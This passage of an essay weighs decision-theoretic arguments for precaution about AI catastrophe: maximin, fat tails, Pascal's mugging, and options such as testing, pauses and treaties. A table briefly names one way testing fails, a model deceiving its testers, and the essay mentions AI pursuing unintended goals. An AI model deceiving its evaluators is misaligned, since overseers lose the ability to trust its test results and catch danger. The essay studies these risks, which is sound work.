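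Maximin might be repaired by treating −1,000 and −1,010 as equally bad, since if everyone dies, it hardly matters whether we spent 10 units first. The worst boxes then tie, and we can break the tie by comparing the next worst box in each row, which is −10 for acting and −1,000 for not acting. This favors acting, as most people who want precaution expect. But it only works when the loss is so complete that the 10 units are negligible by comparison, so it suits extinction better than a survivable disaster.

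We can also be pessimistic in a less drastic way. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. We might give bad outcomes extra weight even when we know their probabilities, or we might lack sharp probabilities and decide as if the true ones were unfavourable. The second approach requires only a range of probabilities, but to apply it consistently we have to be pessimistic about how well the precaution works as well as about the danger. Suppose the danger could have any probability up to 12%, the upper quartile among the experts in the tournament, and acting would remove at least a tenth of it. At the unfavourable end of both ranges, the expected loss is 120 if we don't act and 10 + 108 = 118 if we do, so we should act, though only by a narrow margin. If acting might remove only a twentieth of the danger, its expected loss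 rises to 124 and we should not act.

### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Maximin is not a sensible rule for every choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, whose worst payoff is higher, even if the second has a 99% chance of paying 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. Rawls had imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and thought they would make sure the worst position was tolerable.

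In Gardiner's version, we should use maximin when we have no reliable probabilities, when we care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, when the choices it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and when the threats are realistic. He thinks buying insurance meets these conditions, and that disputes about precaution on climate change are really about whether the conditions hold.

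AI meets the condition about probabilities if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Oddly, their case against using the estimates then helps to justify a rule based only on the worst case. Someone who trusts the estimates, or even a range of them, should compare expected values instead.

Whether we care little about the extra gains depends on what "act" means. Few people would miss the money for some safety research, but patients waiting for new treatments would care a lot about a long halt. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads this condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. That would allow a halt, but it would also forbid accepting any added risk of such an outcome for the sake of ordinary goods, and we accept small risks like that all the time. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that the difficulty is general, because on two plausible formulations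 the principle is hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but Gardiner also needs the cautious choice to guarantee an acceptable one, and a precaution that may fail can't do that. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, raise this objection against the philosopher Henry Shue, who applied Rawls's reasoning to cutting emissions. Rawls could stipulate that there were two well-defined options and that one of them was safe. A real country may cut its emissions and see its industries move abroad, or provoke voters into electing a government that abandons the policy. A country that halts AI development faces the same problems. Gardiner's conditions are also in tension with each other, because a precaution whose sacrifices nobody minds is unlikely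 to guarantee safety, while a strictly enforced worldwide halt would come closer but would give up the most.

The requirement that a threat be realistic excludes cases such as black holes from particle colliders. According to Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on this requirement. It is less clear what makes a threat realistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But YR4 was a realistic threat while the 2% estimate stood, and astronomers were right to keep measuring, so a risk can be speculative in this sense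 and still be serious enough to act on.

It is hard to see what "realistic" could mean except "not too improbable". If so, Gardiner's principle still depends on probability, but only on whether the probability of the danger passes some minimum. That is easier to judge than an exact figure, and the evidence so far is probably enough to say that the danger from AI passes. The principle then gives good support to modest measures and much less to a halt. Some critics reject the whole approach. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses the practices of navigators to argue that no single rule captures what being careful involves.

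### Haller's prudential argument

The philosopher Stephen Haller wanted an argument for precaution that would persuade even people who are unmoved by ethics. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, he starts from computer models of global systems that predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue, though he accepts that the models are uncertain. In his book *Apocalypse Soon?*, he argues that even with the best science, we cannot be sure whether doomsday is likely or unlikely.

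Haller's next step draws on Pascal and on the psychologist and philosopher William James. James called a possibility a "live option" if a person could seriously believe it, and thought that some choices are momentous and cannot be put off. Haller counts global warming, ozone depletion and population growth as live options that force such a choice on us. Since we have to choose without knowing the odds, and one choice risks losing everything we care about, he concludes that it is in our self-interest not to risk the catastrophe, even though avoiding it is expensive and even if we don't believe the models.

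In one way the argument suits AI better than climate change, because many of the estimates for AI concern the next ten or thirty years, when most people now alive expect to be here. With climate change, a selfish person has little reason to pay for benefits to people not yet born. But self-interest doesn't give everyone the same reason for caution about AI. Someone with a fatal illness and two years to live has little selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe in ten years, and faster medical research might save their life.

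Haller also accepts high costs, which Gardiner's conditions would not allow so easily. If scientists cannot determine whether doomsday is likely, they may be equally unable to determine whether the expensive precaution would prevent it. The precaution's success must then be a live option, so Haller's reasoning applies only to measures that could plausibly work.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on fat tails

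The economist Martin Weitzman tried to show mathematically that ignorance can be a reason for precaution. His argument is about the *tail* of a probability distribution, which is the part that covers extreme outcomes. Suppose that each level of damage is twice as bad as the one before. If each level is also only a quarter as likely, the tail is thin, and extreme damage adds little to the expected total. If each level is half as likely, the tail is fat:

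| Damage | Probability (thin tail) | Added to expected damage | Probability (fat tail) | Added to expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 18.75% | 0.375 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 0.19 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.2% | 0.09 | 6.25% | 0.5 |
| All levels, without end | 100% | 1.5 | 100% | No limit |

With the fat tail, every further level adds another half, so the expected damage grows without limit even though the damage is usually small.

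In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that climate damage has a fat tail because we do not know the structure of the climate system. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve centered on zero, but we do not know whether its standard deviation is 1 or 3. If we use the average, 2, the chance of a result above 6 is about 0.13%. If we instead treat 1 and 3 as equally likely, the chance is about 1.1%, more than eight times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the standard deviation is 3. Learning from data helps, but Weitzman showed that the tail can remain fat when data is limited.

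Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that losses hurt more as people get poorer. In many economic models the harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero, as it does with the logarithm of wealth in the Kelly criterion. He called the result the "dismal theorem". In the words of Nordhaus (2010), society then has "an indefinitely large expected loss" from unlikely disasters, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. The loss can also outweigh the discounting of future years, which would otherwise make a distant catastrophe count for very little.

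William Nordhaus, who had built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which he doubted the climate met. According to *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017), Nordhaus argued that a catastrophe would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damage from warming, and governments that stayed improbably complacent as the danger signs appeared. If, for illustration, these were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8,000. Nordhaus added that if we accepted the theorem we would "drown in a sea of anxiety", since many other dangers might have fat tails too.

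Nordhaus's point about governments carries less weight for AI, which might give far less warning than the climate. Weitzman's mathematics is also hard to apply to AI, because he estimated a distribution from 22 climate studies and nothing comparable exists for AI. Ignorance about AI also makes the good tail fatter, since the benefits might be far larger than anyone expects. The bad tail still counts for more if each further gain in wealth matters less to people than the last, but an optimist like Aaronson, who values answers to the great unanswered questions, might not share that assumption.

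Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the mathematics. He gave the example of a homeowner with two equally credible advisers, one who says fire insurance is unnecessary and one who says it is essential. It would be foolish to choose between them by tossing a coin, because going without insurance that was needed is much worse than buying insurance that wasn't.

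Rendall supposes that one adviser thinks the house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and the other thinks 1 in 1,000. The insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 after a fire. The homeowner gives the optimist a 60% chance of being right. The combined probability of a fire is then 0.046%, which makes the insurance worth about $230, so the homeowner should buy it despite believing that the optimist, who advises against it, is probably right.

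We can apply the same method to the tournament. If we trust the median expert and the median superforecaster equally, the combined probability of extinction by AI is about 1.7%. That is high enough to justify the precaution in the running example if the precaution always works. If it removes only a fifth of the danger, the probability would have to be 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the equal weights have no better basis than the estimates. They may be right, but a government that ignores the experts is also choosing a weight, because it gives their estimates a weight of zero.

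The economist Paul Krugman drew the popular lesson from Weitzman that uncertainty strengthens the case for action. First Things' *Pascal's Green Wager* objected that Pascal's argument needs an infinite stake, and Krugman's was finite. Rendall thinks the finite stake is an advantage. If a ruined planet were infinitely bad, cutting emissions would be infinitely bad too, since cuts might conceivably cause a depression, then militarist governments, then nuclear war. If the loss is enormous but finite, we can argue for cuts because burning more fossil fuel is more likely to lead to disaster. The fat tail also becomes manageable. If the damage in the table is counted in lives and capped at the world's population, it can double only about 33 times, and the expected loss is about 17 lives instead of unlimited.

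Rendall would limit this reasoning to a few dangers where we have a well-supported account of the cause and good reason to think one choice is riskier than the other. In 2017 he gave climate change and nuclear war as examples. AI is a harder case on both counts, because experts still disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting the technology would make a catastrophe more likely.

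## The objection that the argument is a Pascal's mugging

Critics often call the case for caution about AI a Pascal's mugging. They mean that the threatened loss is so large that even a tiny probability of it determines the choice. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint that the argument repeats Pascal's wager. The wager depends on an infinite stake, so anyone who distrusts infinity can reject it, but a mugging works with finite stakes.

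Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and the mugger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

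Bigger threats are presumably less likely to be true, but Yudkowsky's point is that their probability may not fall fast enough. On one standard way of making Occam's razor precise, a hypothesis becomes half as probable with each binary digit added to the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can describe a gigantic number. Suppose we give a threat against 27 people a probability of one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and each extra arrow adds eight binary digits, which divides the probability by 256:

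| People threatened | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 = 27 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000000000000027 |
| 3↑↑3 = 7.6 trillion | 1 in 256 × 10¹⁵ | 0.00003 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 1 in 65,536 × 10¹⁵ | Too many to write out |

From the first row to the second, the probability falls by a factor of 256 while the number of people rises by a factor of about 280 billion, and by the third row the probability hardly matters.

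Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal into handing over his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep a promise, so the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the man has that much money. The mugger then claims magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness, so Pascal can no longer object that a huge reward is harder to deliver than a small one. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days for the loss of one.

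Pascal named his probability before he heard the final offer, and he could have kept his wallet by lowering it as fast as the promised reward grew. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) explains the problem with that policy. Suppose a stranger offers to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and you give the offer a probability smaller than one divided by that number. You would have to keep disbelieving the stranger even if they snapped their fingers and a giant silhouette appeared, because no evidence a human could observe would be strong enough to overcome such a small starting probability.

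Hájek and Jackson report another defence, that for every mugger who rewards people for paying there might be one who rewards them for refusing. But the two possibilities cancel only if they are exactly equally likely. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and even a slight tendency to do so leaves a huge expected gain from paying when 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake. Hájek and Jackson add that if Pascal is right to pay the mugger, he should also hand his wallet to a stranger in a crowd without being asked, because any stranger might have the same powers.

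### Infinite stakes

If the stake is infinite, expected value gives Pascal no reason to prefer paying the mugger to refusing. Tossing a coin or eating a hamburger has the same infinite expected value as wagering for God, because either might lead to wagering for God. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) extends this point to everything anyone could do, even practising devil worship. Every action therefore has the same expected value, and the decision matrix gives no reason to choose one over another. Pascal's argument was attractive because it worked for any probability above zero, but it fails because any action with some chance of leading to the infinite reward also has infinite expected value.

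If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, all AI policies that leave any chance of extinction tie in the same way. With Leben's threshold, only those that leave a plausible chance tie. Adding a chance of infinite gain, such as an AI that gave everyone endless happy life, makes the problem worse because, as Tarsney (2019) notes in *Exceeding Expectations*, an option with some chance of both infinite gain and infinite loss cannot be compared with any other.

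We could break the tie by choosing whatever makes the infinite loss least likely, since a 10% chance of an infinite loss is surely better than a 90% chance. Some mathematicians have built number systems in which half of infinity is less than infinity, which gives the same ranking. But with either approach, we would still have to adopt a policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, whatever it did to everyone's health, income and freedom.

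Standard decision theory avoids these problems by excluding infinite values. It assumes that if you prefer some prize to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing, then some gamble between the prize and nothing is exactly as good as the dollar. No such gamble exists for an infinite prize, since any nonzero chance of winning it is worth more than a dollar and no chance is worth less. Anyone who wants to compare AI policies with a decision matrix has to give extinction a finite value, and then has to answer the mugging form of the objection.

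### Whether the probabilities are minute

The usual reply is that nobody is relying on a tiny probability. The blogger Ozy Brennan argues this in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, after asking people who work in AI safety how likely they think human extinction is in the next decade. They give figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, but never one in a sextillion. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, which is still an ordinary probability, roughly the share of people who have red hair. Acting on probabilities like these is no more Pascalian than dropping in at a library that gives away ice cream one day a week when you cannot remember which day.

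Brennan agrees with the critics that tiny probabilities are a bad basis for action, partly because of the *optimizer's curse*. When we compare many options using rough estimates, the one that looks best is often one we have overrated, and the rougher the estimates, the more we are likely to have overrated it. A plan with a one in a sextillion chance of improving a future of septillions of people will look very good by an estimate that nobody can check.

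People also take precautions against risks far below 1%. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and airlines train every pilot to land on the remaining engine. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to kill most life on Earth, although the chance of such a collision is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. If these precautions are reasonable, a probability of one in a million is not small enough to make an argument a Pascal's mugging. How well we know the probability also seems to matter. Records of past flights and observations of asteroids support these figures, while Bostrom's Pascal made his up. The estimates for AI are in between. They are far too large to be Pascalian, but they rest mostly on personal judgment, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor reject them. Their complaint is reasonable, but it is a different objection from Pascal's mugging.

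Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that AI is likely to kill everyone, rejects the charge too. He came to regret inventing the term "Pascal's mugging" because people began applying it to any appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability was low. He thinks the flaw in Pascal's wager is the low probability, not the high stakes. He has disowned any argument for work on existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a large impact. If one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he expects that another has a better chance.

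A rejoinder published in April 2026 accepts that the probability of catastrophe is high but denies that this answers the objection. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you protest that this is a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it cannot be, because the chance of hell is 50%. You would still keep your wallet, because the relevant probability is the chance that handing it over would change the outcome, which is tiny.

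This seems right, so a high estimate of the danger is not enough to rebut the charge. According to the rejoinder, one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is nevertheless high enough to act on, because the situation is still unsettled and almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. The second reason is rather weak, because the same chains of acquaintance connect those leaders to everyone who wants something different from them, and few requests survive being passed along four times.

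### Three probabilities

Much of the disagreement comes from using "probability" for three things: the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, the chance that a policy averts it, and the chance that one person's effort does. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, and a policy would cut that risk by a fifth, or two percentage points. Suppose also that a million people work for the policy and each accounts for a millionth of its effect.

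| Event | Probability | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe comes if nobody acts | 10% | 800 million lost |
| The policy averts it | 2% | 160 million saved |
| One person's effort averts it | 2 in 100 million | 160 saved |

A government deciding whether to adopt the policy should use the 2%, which is the *p* × *r* of the break-even formula. That is an ordinary probability, so the charge of mugging does not apply. The charge would apply to a policy with a tiny chance of working, however likely the catastrophe was. Someone deciding whether to spend a career on the problem should use the 2 in 100 million. A reader of Brennan's post who works in AI safety thought the best version of the objection was that a typical person's influence on the risk is tiny, even if the risk itself is not.

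Two in 100 million is well below one in a million, but it is similar to the chance that a single vote decides a close national election, which many people take seriously. One rough estimate puts that chance at between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters, or between 1 and 10 in 100 million if there are 100 million voters. Voting can still be worthwhile for someone who cares about the whole country, because the result affects so many people. Yudkowsky argues more generally that any large effort that either succeeds or fails can be divided into contributions that each have a minute chance of being decisive. He considers contributing Pascalian only if the whole effort has a minute chance of success.

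That answers the objection in principle, but the figure of 160 lives depends on an invented share of one millionth. The chance that a vote is decisive can be estimated from a model and past election results, but nobody has anything similar for a career in AI safety. If the true share is a billionth, the expected saving is 0.16 lives, and most people could do more good in other ways. The shares are also unlikely to be equal. Someone who drafts a treaty may have thousands of times the influence of someone who signs a petition, and some people's efforts may make matters worse.

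Gowers wrote that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million expected lives, but he was estimating what a group could achieve. His 0.1% belongs in the table's middle row, where it would be a twentieth of the policy's effect. If 1,000 mathematicians shared the credit equally, each would have a one in a million chance of making the difference and would save 8,000 expected lives. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal and soon afterwards founded the institute that Gowers advises, admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory. He still wants mathematicians to help because he thinks the problem needs everyone who can contribute.

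### The cost of ignoring minute probabilities

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is so hard to find a rule that lets us ignore tiny probabilities altogether. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps making offers, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

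| Exchanges made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | About 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each exchange seems well worth making, but if you make them all, you trade a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. On a *reckless* theory, you should make every exchange, and you should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a greater one, however small the chance, if the greater good is large enough. On a *timid* theory, you should reject at least one exchange, because some slight drop in probability is not worth accepting however much you would gain in return. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better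 than C, then A is better than C.

One timid theory, which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714, is to ignore every probability below some threshold. Its most obvious fault is that the answer depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. We could divide a 10% risk of AI catastrophe into a billion equally likely scenarios, each specifying the date, the company and the weapon. Each scenario would have a probability of one in 10 billion, so with a threshold of one in a million we would ignore them all. The same threshold would imply that none of the million people in the previous example should act, although together they would save 160 million expected lives.

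Beckstead and Thomas correct the first of these faults by applying the threshold to the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes instead of to each outcome separately. But the corrected rule is still timid, and they argue against timidity in general. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 lives, and that under a timid theory no number of lives saved with a 9.9% chance would be better. Suppose the machine is then adjusted so that it saves ten times as many people in 99% of the cases where it works and one fewer in the other 1%. That is clearly an improvement. After 1,000 such adjustments, each affecting the same 99% and 1% of cases, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every adjustment is an improvement, the final machine must be better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory.

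We could also be timid by setting an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. If we count only people now alive, deaths have such a limit, because a catastrophe can kill at most eight billion of them. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of killing them all amounts to 0.000008 expected deaths, so a mugger would need a more believable story to justify a large payment. But a limit on the total value of the world strangely implies that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value if happy civilisations in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to the limit.

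A reckless theory puts any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite good, which brings back the trouble with Pascal's wager. It also implies, as Russell describes in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), that any bad outcome, however terrible, is preferable to a minute chance of some far worse one. Hájek and Jackson report that some philosophers accept this view because they think the alternatives are worse, while others find that plausible principles support both sides. Eric Schwitzgebel says in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that decision theory is a tool that breaks when the values are huge, and that we can then put it aside, as people did for most of history. That deals with the mugger, but it does not specify how large the values must be before we put the theory aside, which is what people disagree about with AI.

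Tarsney makes a more precise proposal, based on stochastic dominance. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. By itself, a rule against choosing dominated options excludes very few options. An even chance of three units or nothing has a higher expected value than one unit for certain, but does not dominate it, because the certain unit gives a better chance of getting at least one. But Tarsney points out that the rule becomes much more demanding if we care about the total value in the world and are very unsure how much there is already.

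Suppose we are so unsure that adding one unit for certain reduces the chance of any given very low total by only a thousandth of that chance. A 50% chance of adding three units reduces it by about 1.5 thousandths, so the gamble now protects us better even against low totals and can dominate the certain unit. A gamble with a one in a million chance of winning can reduce it by no more than a millionth, however large the prize, so it cannot dominate. Tarsney's rule can therefore require us to take many ordinary good bets while leaving us free to refuse the mugger.

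A policy with a 2% chance of preventing catastrophe could pass this test, while one person's 2-in-100-million chance would fail. But the threshold of one in a thousand is only an example, and the more uncertain we are about the rest of the universe, the smaller the chances that can pass. Tarsney admits that it seems implausible at first for our duties to depend on that uncertainty. In his view, someone may rationally devote a career to AI safety on a minute chance of success, but it is not a mistake to decline.

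### Stakes that include future generations

When real arguments about extinction resemble muggings, it is usually because they count people who are not yet born. In a 2013 paper that Tarsney quotes, Bostrom estimates that our descendants might number 10⁵² and gives the estimate a 1% chance of being right. Even then, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³⁰ expected lives, which outweighs any good we could do for people alive today.

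*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, presents this kind of calculation as a mugging that needs no magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that makes his beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish the cure, so Pascal must buy him a pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, for a combined probability of one in a quadrillion. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, and the pint saves ten of them in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, which reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days at the dialogue's figure of 20,000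 days per life (the stranger mistakenly says 200). If Pascal counted only the eight billion people alive now, the pint would save about four hours of one person's life in expectation.

The stranger then warns Pascal that every action is a mugging of this kind. Driving to one grocery shop might cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might provoke some future leader into a rash decision, so the two risks cancel. The stranger answers that the risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that with so many lives at stake even the smallest difference should decide where Pascal shops. This is hard to refute if Pascal maximises expected value, but he has no idea which shop is riskier. For AI, we at least have some evidence about which precautions reduce the danger, even if people disagree about it.

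In 2000, the physicist Adrian Kent criticised colleagues who found it reassuring that a particle collider had at most a 2 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that this limit still allowed about 100,000 expected deaths, or very roughly 10¹³ if future people count. But he also thinks that, because of the possibility of Pascal's mugging, before we trust such a figure we need to be confident of a minimum for the probability and a maximum for the impact, and to have looked for other dangers whose probability multiplied by impact is equally large. Balfour's shopper fails the last check because he can invent a rival danger for every shop.

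The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the impact. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think extinction is likely should put a lower value on the future, because humanity probably won't survive to enjoy it. His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of surviving this century, counting this century and all that follow, is then *v*/*r*, which equals the value of five centuries at a risk of 20% and fifty at 2%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk means removing two percentage points in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and is worth a tenth of a century in both. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century.

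The value rises if later centuries are better than this one, but it is still much lower when the risk is high:

| Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every century is equally good | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |

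Thorstad thinks the best way to defend astronomical stakes is the *time of perils* hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last about a million more, so cutting the present risk by a tenth, to 18%, adds about 20,000 expected centuries. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a fall in risk. People who expect advanced AI to protect humanity from other dangers may have a reason to expect one, but they would need to show that the protection will last for thousands of centuries.

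Thorstad's critics reply that they don't need to show the hypothesis is likely. If it has a 1% chance of being true, removing a tenth of the risk is still worth about 200 centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that he can avoid this conclusion only by giving a long, safe future almost no chance. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than people assume. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years in one case and 10,000 in the other. The average is 5,500 years, most of which comes from the lower risk.

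Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He cites, for example, Chappell's claim that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes establishes high stakes in expectation". Thorstad objects that his critics have given an implausible claim a respectable probability without offering much new evidence for it. This is fair, because a claim about risk a million years from now might deserve a probability of 1% or 0.01%, and the expected stakes shrink in proportion. His critics are also right that making the expected stakes small would require great confidence that the claim is false.

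A government considering the policy in the earlier example doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because the 160 million expected lives are all those of people alive now, and Thorstad's model does not reduce their number. The dispute matters for a plan with perhaps a one in a trillion chance of working. Such a plan would save 0.008 expected lives in the present population, so the case for it has to rest on future generations, and Thorstad's doubts apply to it in full.

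## Precautions that fail or bring dangers of their own

A decision matrix puts very different actions in the same row, such as a mathematician joining a safety institute, a government ordering companies to test their models, and a company stopping the training of new ones. These actions have very different chances of preventing a catastrophe, so we can't assign a value to the effectiveness *r* in the break-even formula until we specify the action.

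| What "act" might mean | Who has to agree | How it could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety research** | Researchers and funders | Makes powerful AI easier to control | The results come too late or nobody uses them |
| **Required testing** | One government | Finds dangerous models before release | A model deceives its testers |
| **A pause by one company** | That company | Buys time and may persuade others | Less careful rivals take the lead |
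| **A conditional pause** | One company, then its rivals | The same, with less of the lead at stake | The company misjudges what its rivals are doing |
| **A treaty** | Several governments | Ends the race | Governments never sign it, or cheat |

Some precautions do little without others. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes between progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. A test that identifies a dangerous model prevents nothing if the company releases the model anyway. If tests catch half of all dangerous models and companies hold back half of those, testing stops the release of only a quarter of dangerous models.

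Advocates also have to consider how likely a precaution is to be adopted. A treaty that would remove 80% of the danger but has a 10% chance of coming into force removes 8% on average, slightly less than a research programme that is certain to remove 10%. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) treats research and slowing down as competing for the same money and effort, so backing one can weaken the other.

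Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, find the same ambiguity in the phrase "precautionary measure". It can mean giving up the risky activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm, or arranging in advance to repair it. Plans for repair can help a good deal with cyberattacks but are useless against extinction.

Proposals for slowing AI are especially easy to confuse with one another. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by Scott Alexander, a supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, while the opponent keeps replying that China would win if America paused alone. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a pause from "pacing", which means choosing how fast development goes, and complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his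 ideas for legislation in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found five principles in them: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Someone could reasonably accept the first four and reject the last.

### The dispute over unilateral pauses

Alexander believes the danger is real, but his autumn 2026 post *Against SURA* opposes one way of acting on it, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI companies that take the danger seriously should stop even if they expect their rivals to carry on. Under SURA, their employees, including those who work on safety, should also resign, and countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily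 restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do.

Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin's summary of Plan C (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the careful companies widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together, concentrate on making one system safe, and release it just before the less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stop now, they will have no lead to use for safety work later.

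The economics blogger Nicholas Decker supported Alexander with an argument about incentives. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models more closely during training and by delaying when something looks risky, but both are expensive. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), Decker argues that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them, and that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) Anthropic had given a similar warning in June. It wanted developers to have a way to slow or pause, but thought a unilateral slowdown could make everyone less safe if less cautious developers continued, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

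A matrix makes it easier to see what this argument needs. In a comment on a later post, RogerDearnaley supposed that things have an 80% chance of going right if a careful company builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Those figures give a 20% and a 40% chance of catastrophe. The other numbers here are invented:

| | Rivals would follow a pause | Rivals would race on |
|---|---|---|
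| **Keep building** | 20% | 20% |
| **Pause for good** | 5% | 40% |
| **Pause, then resume if nobody follows** | 5% | 25% |

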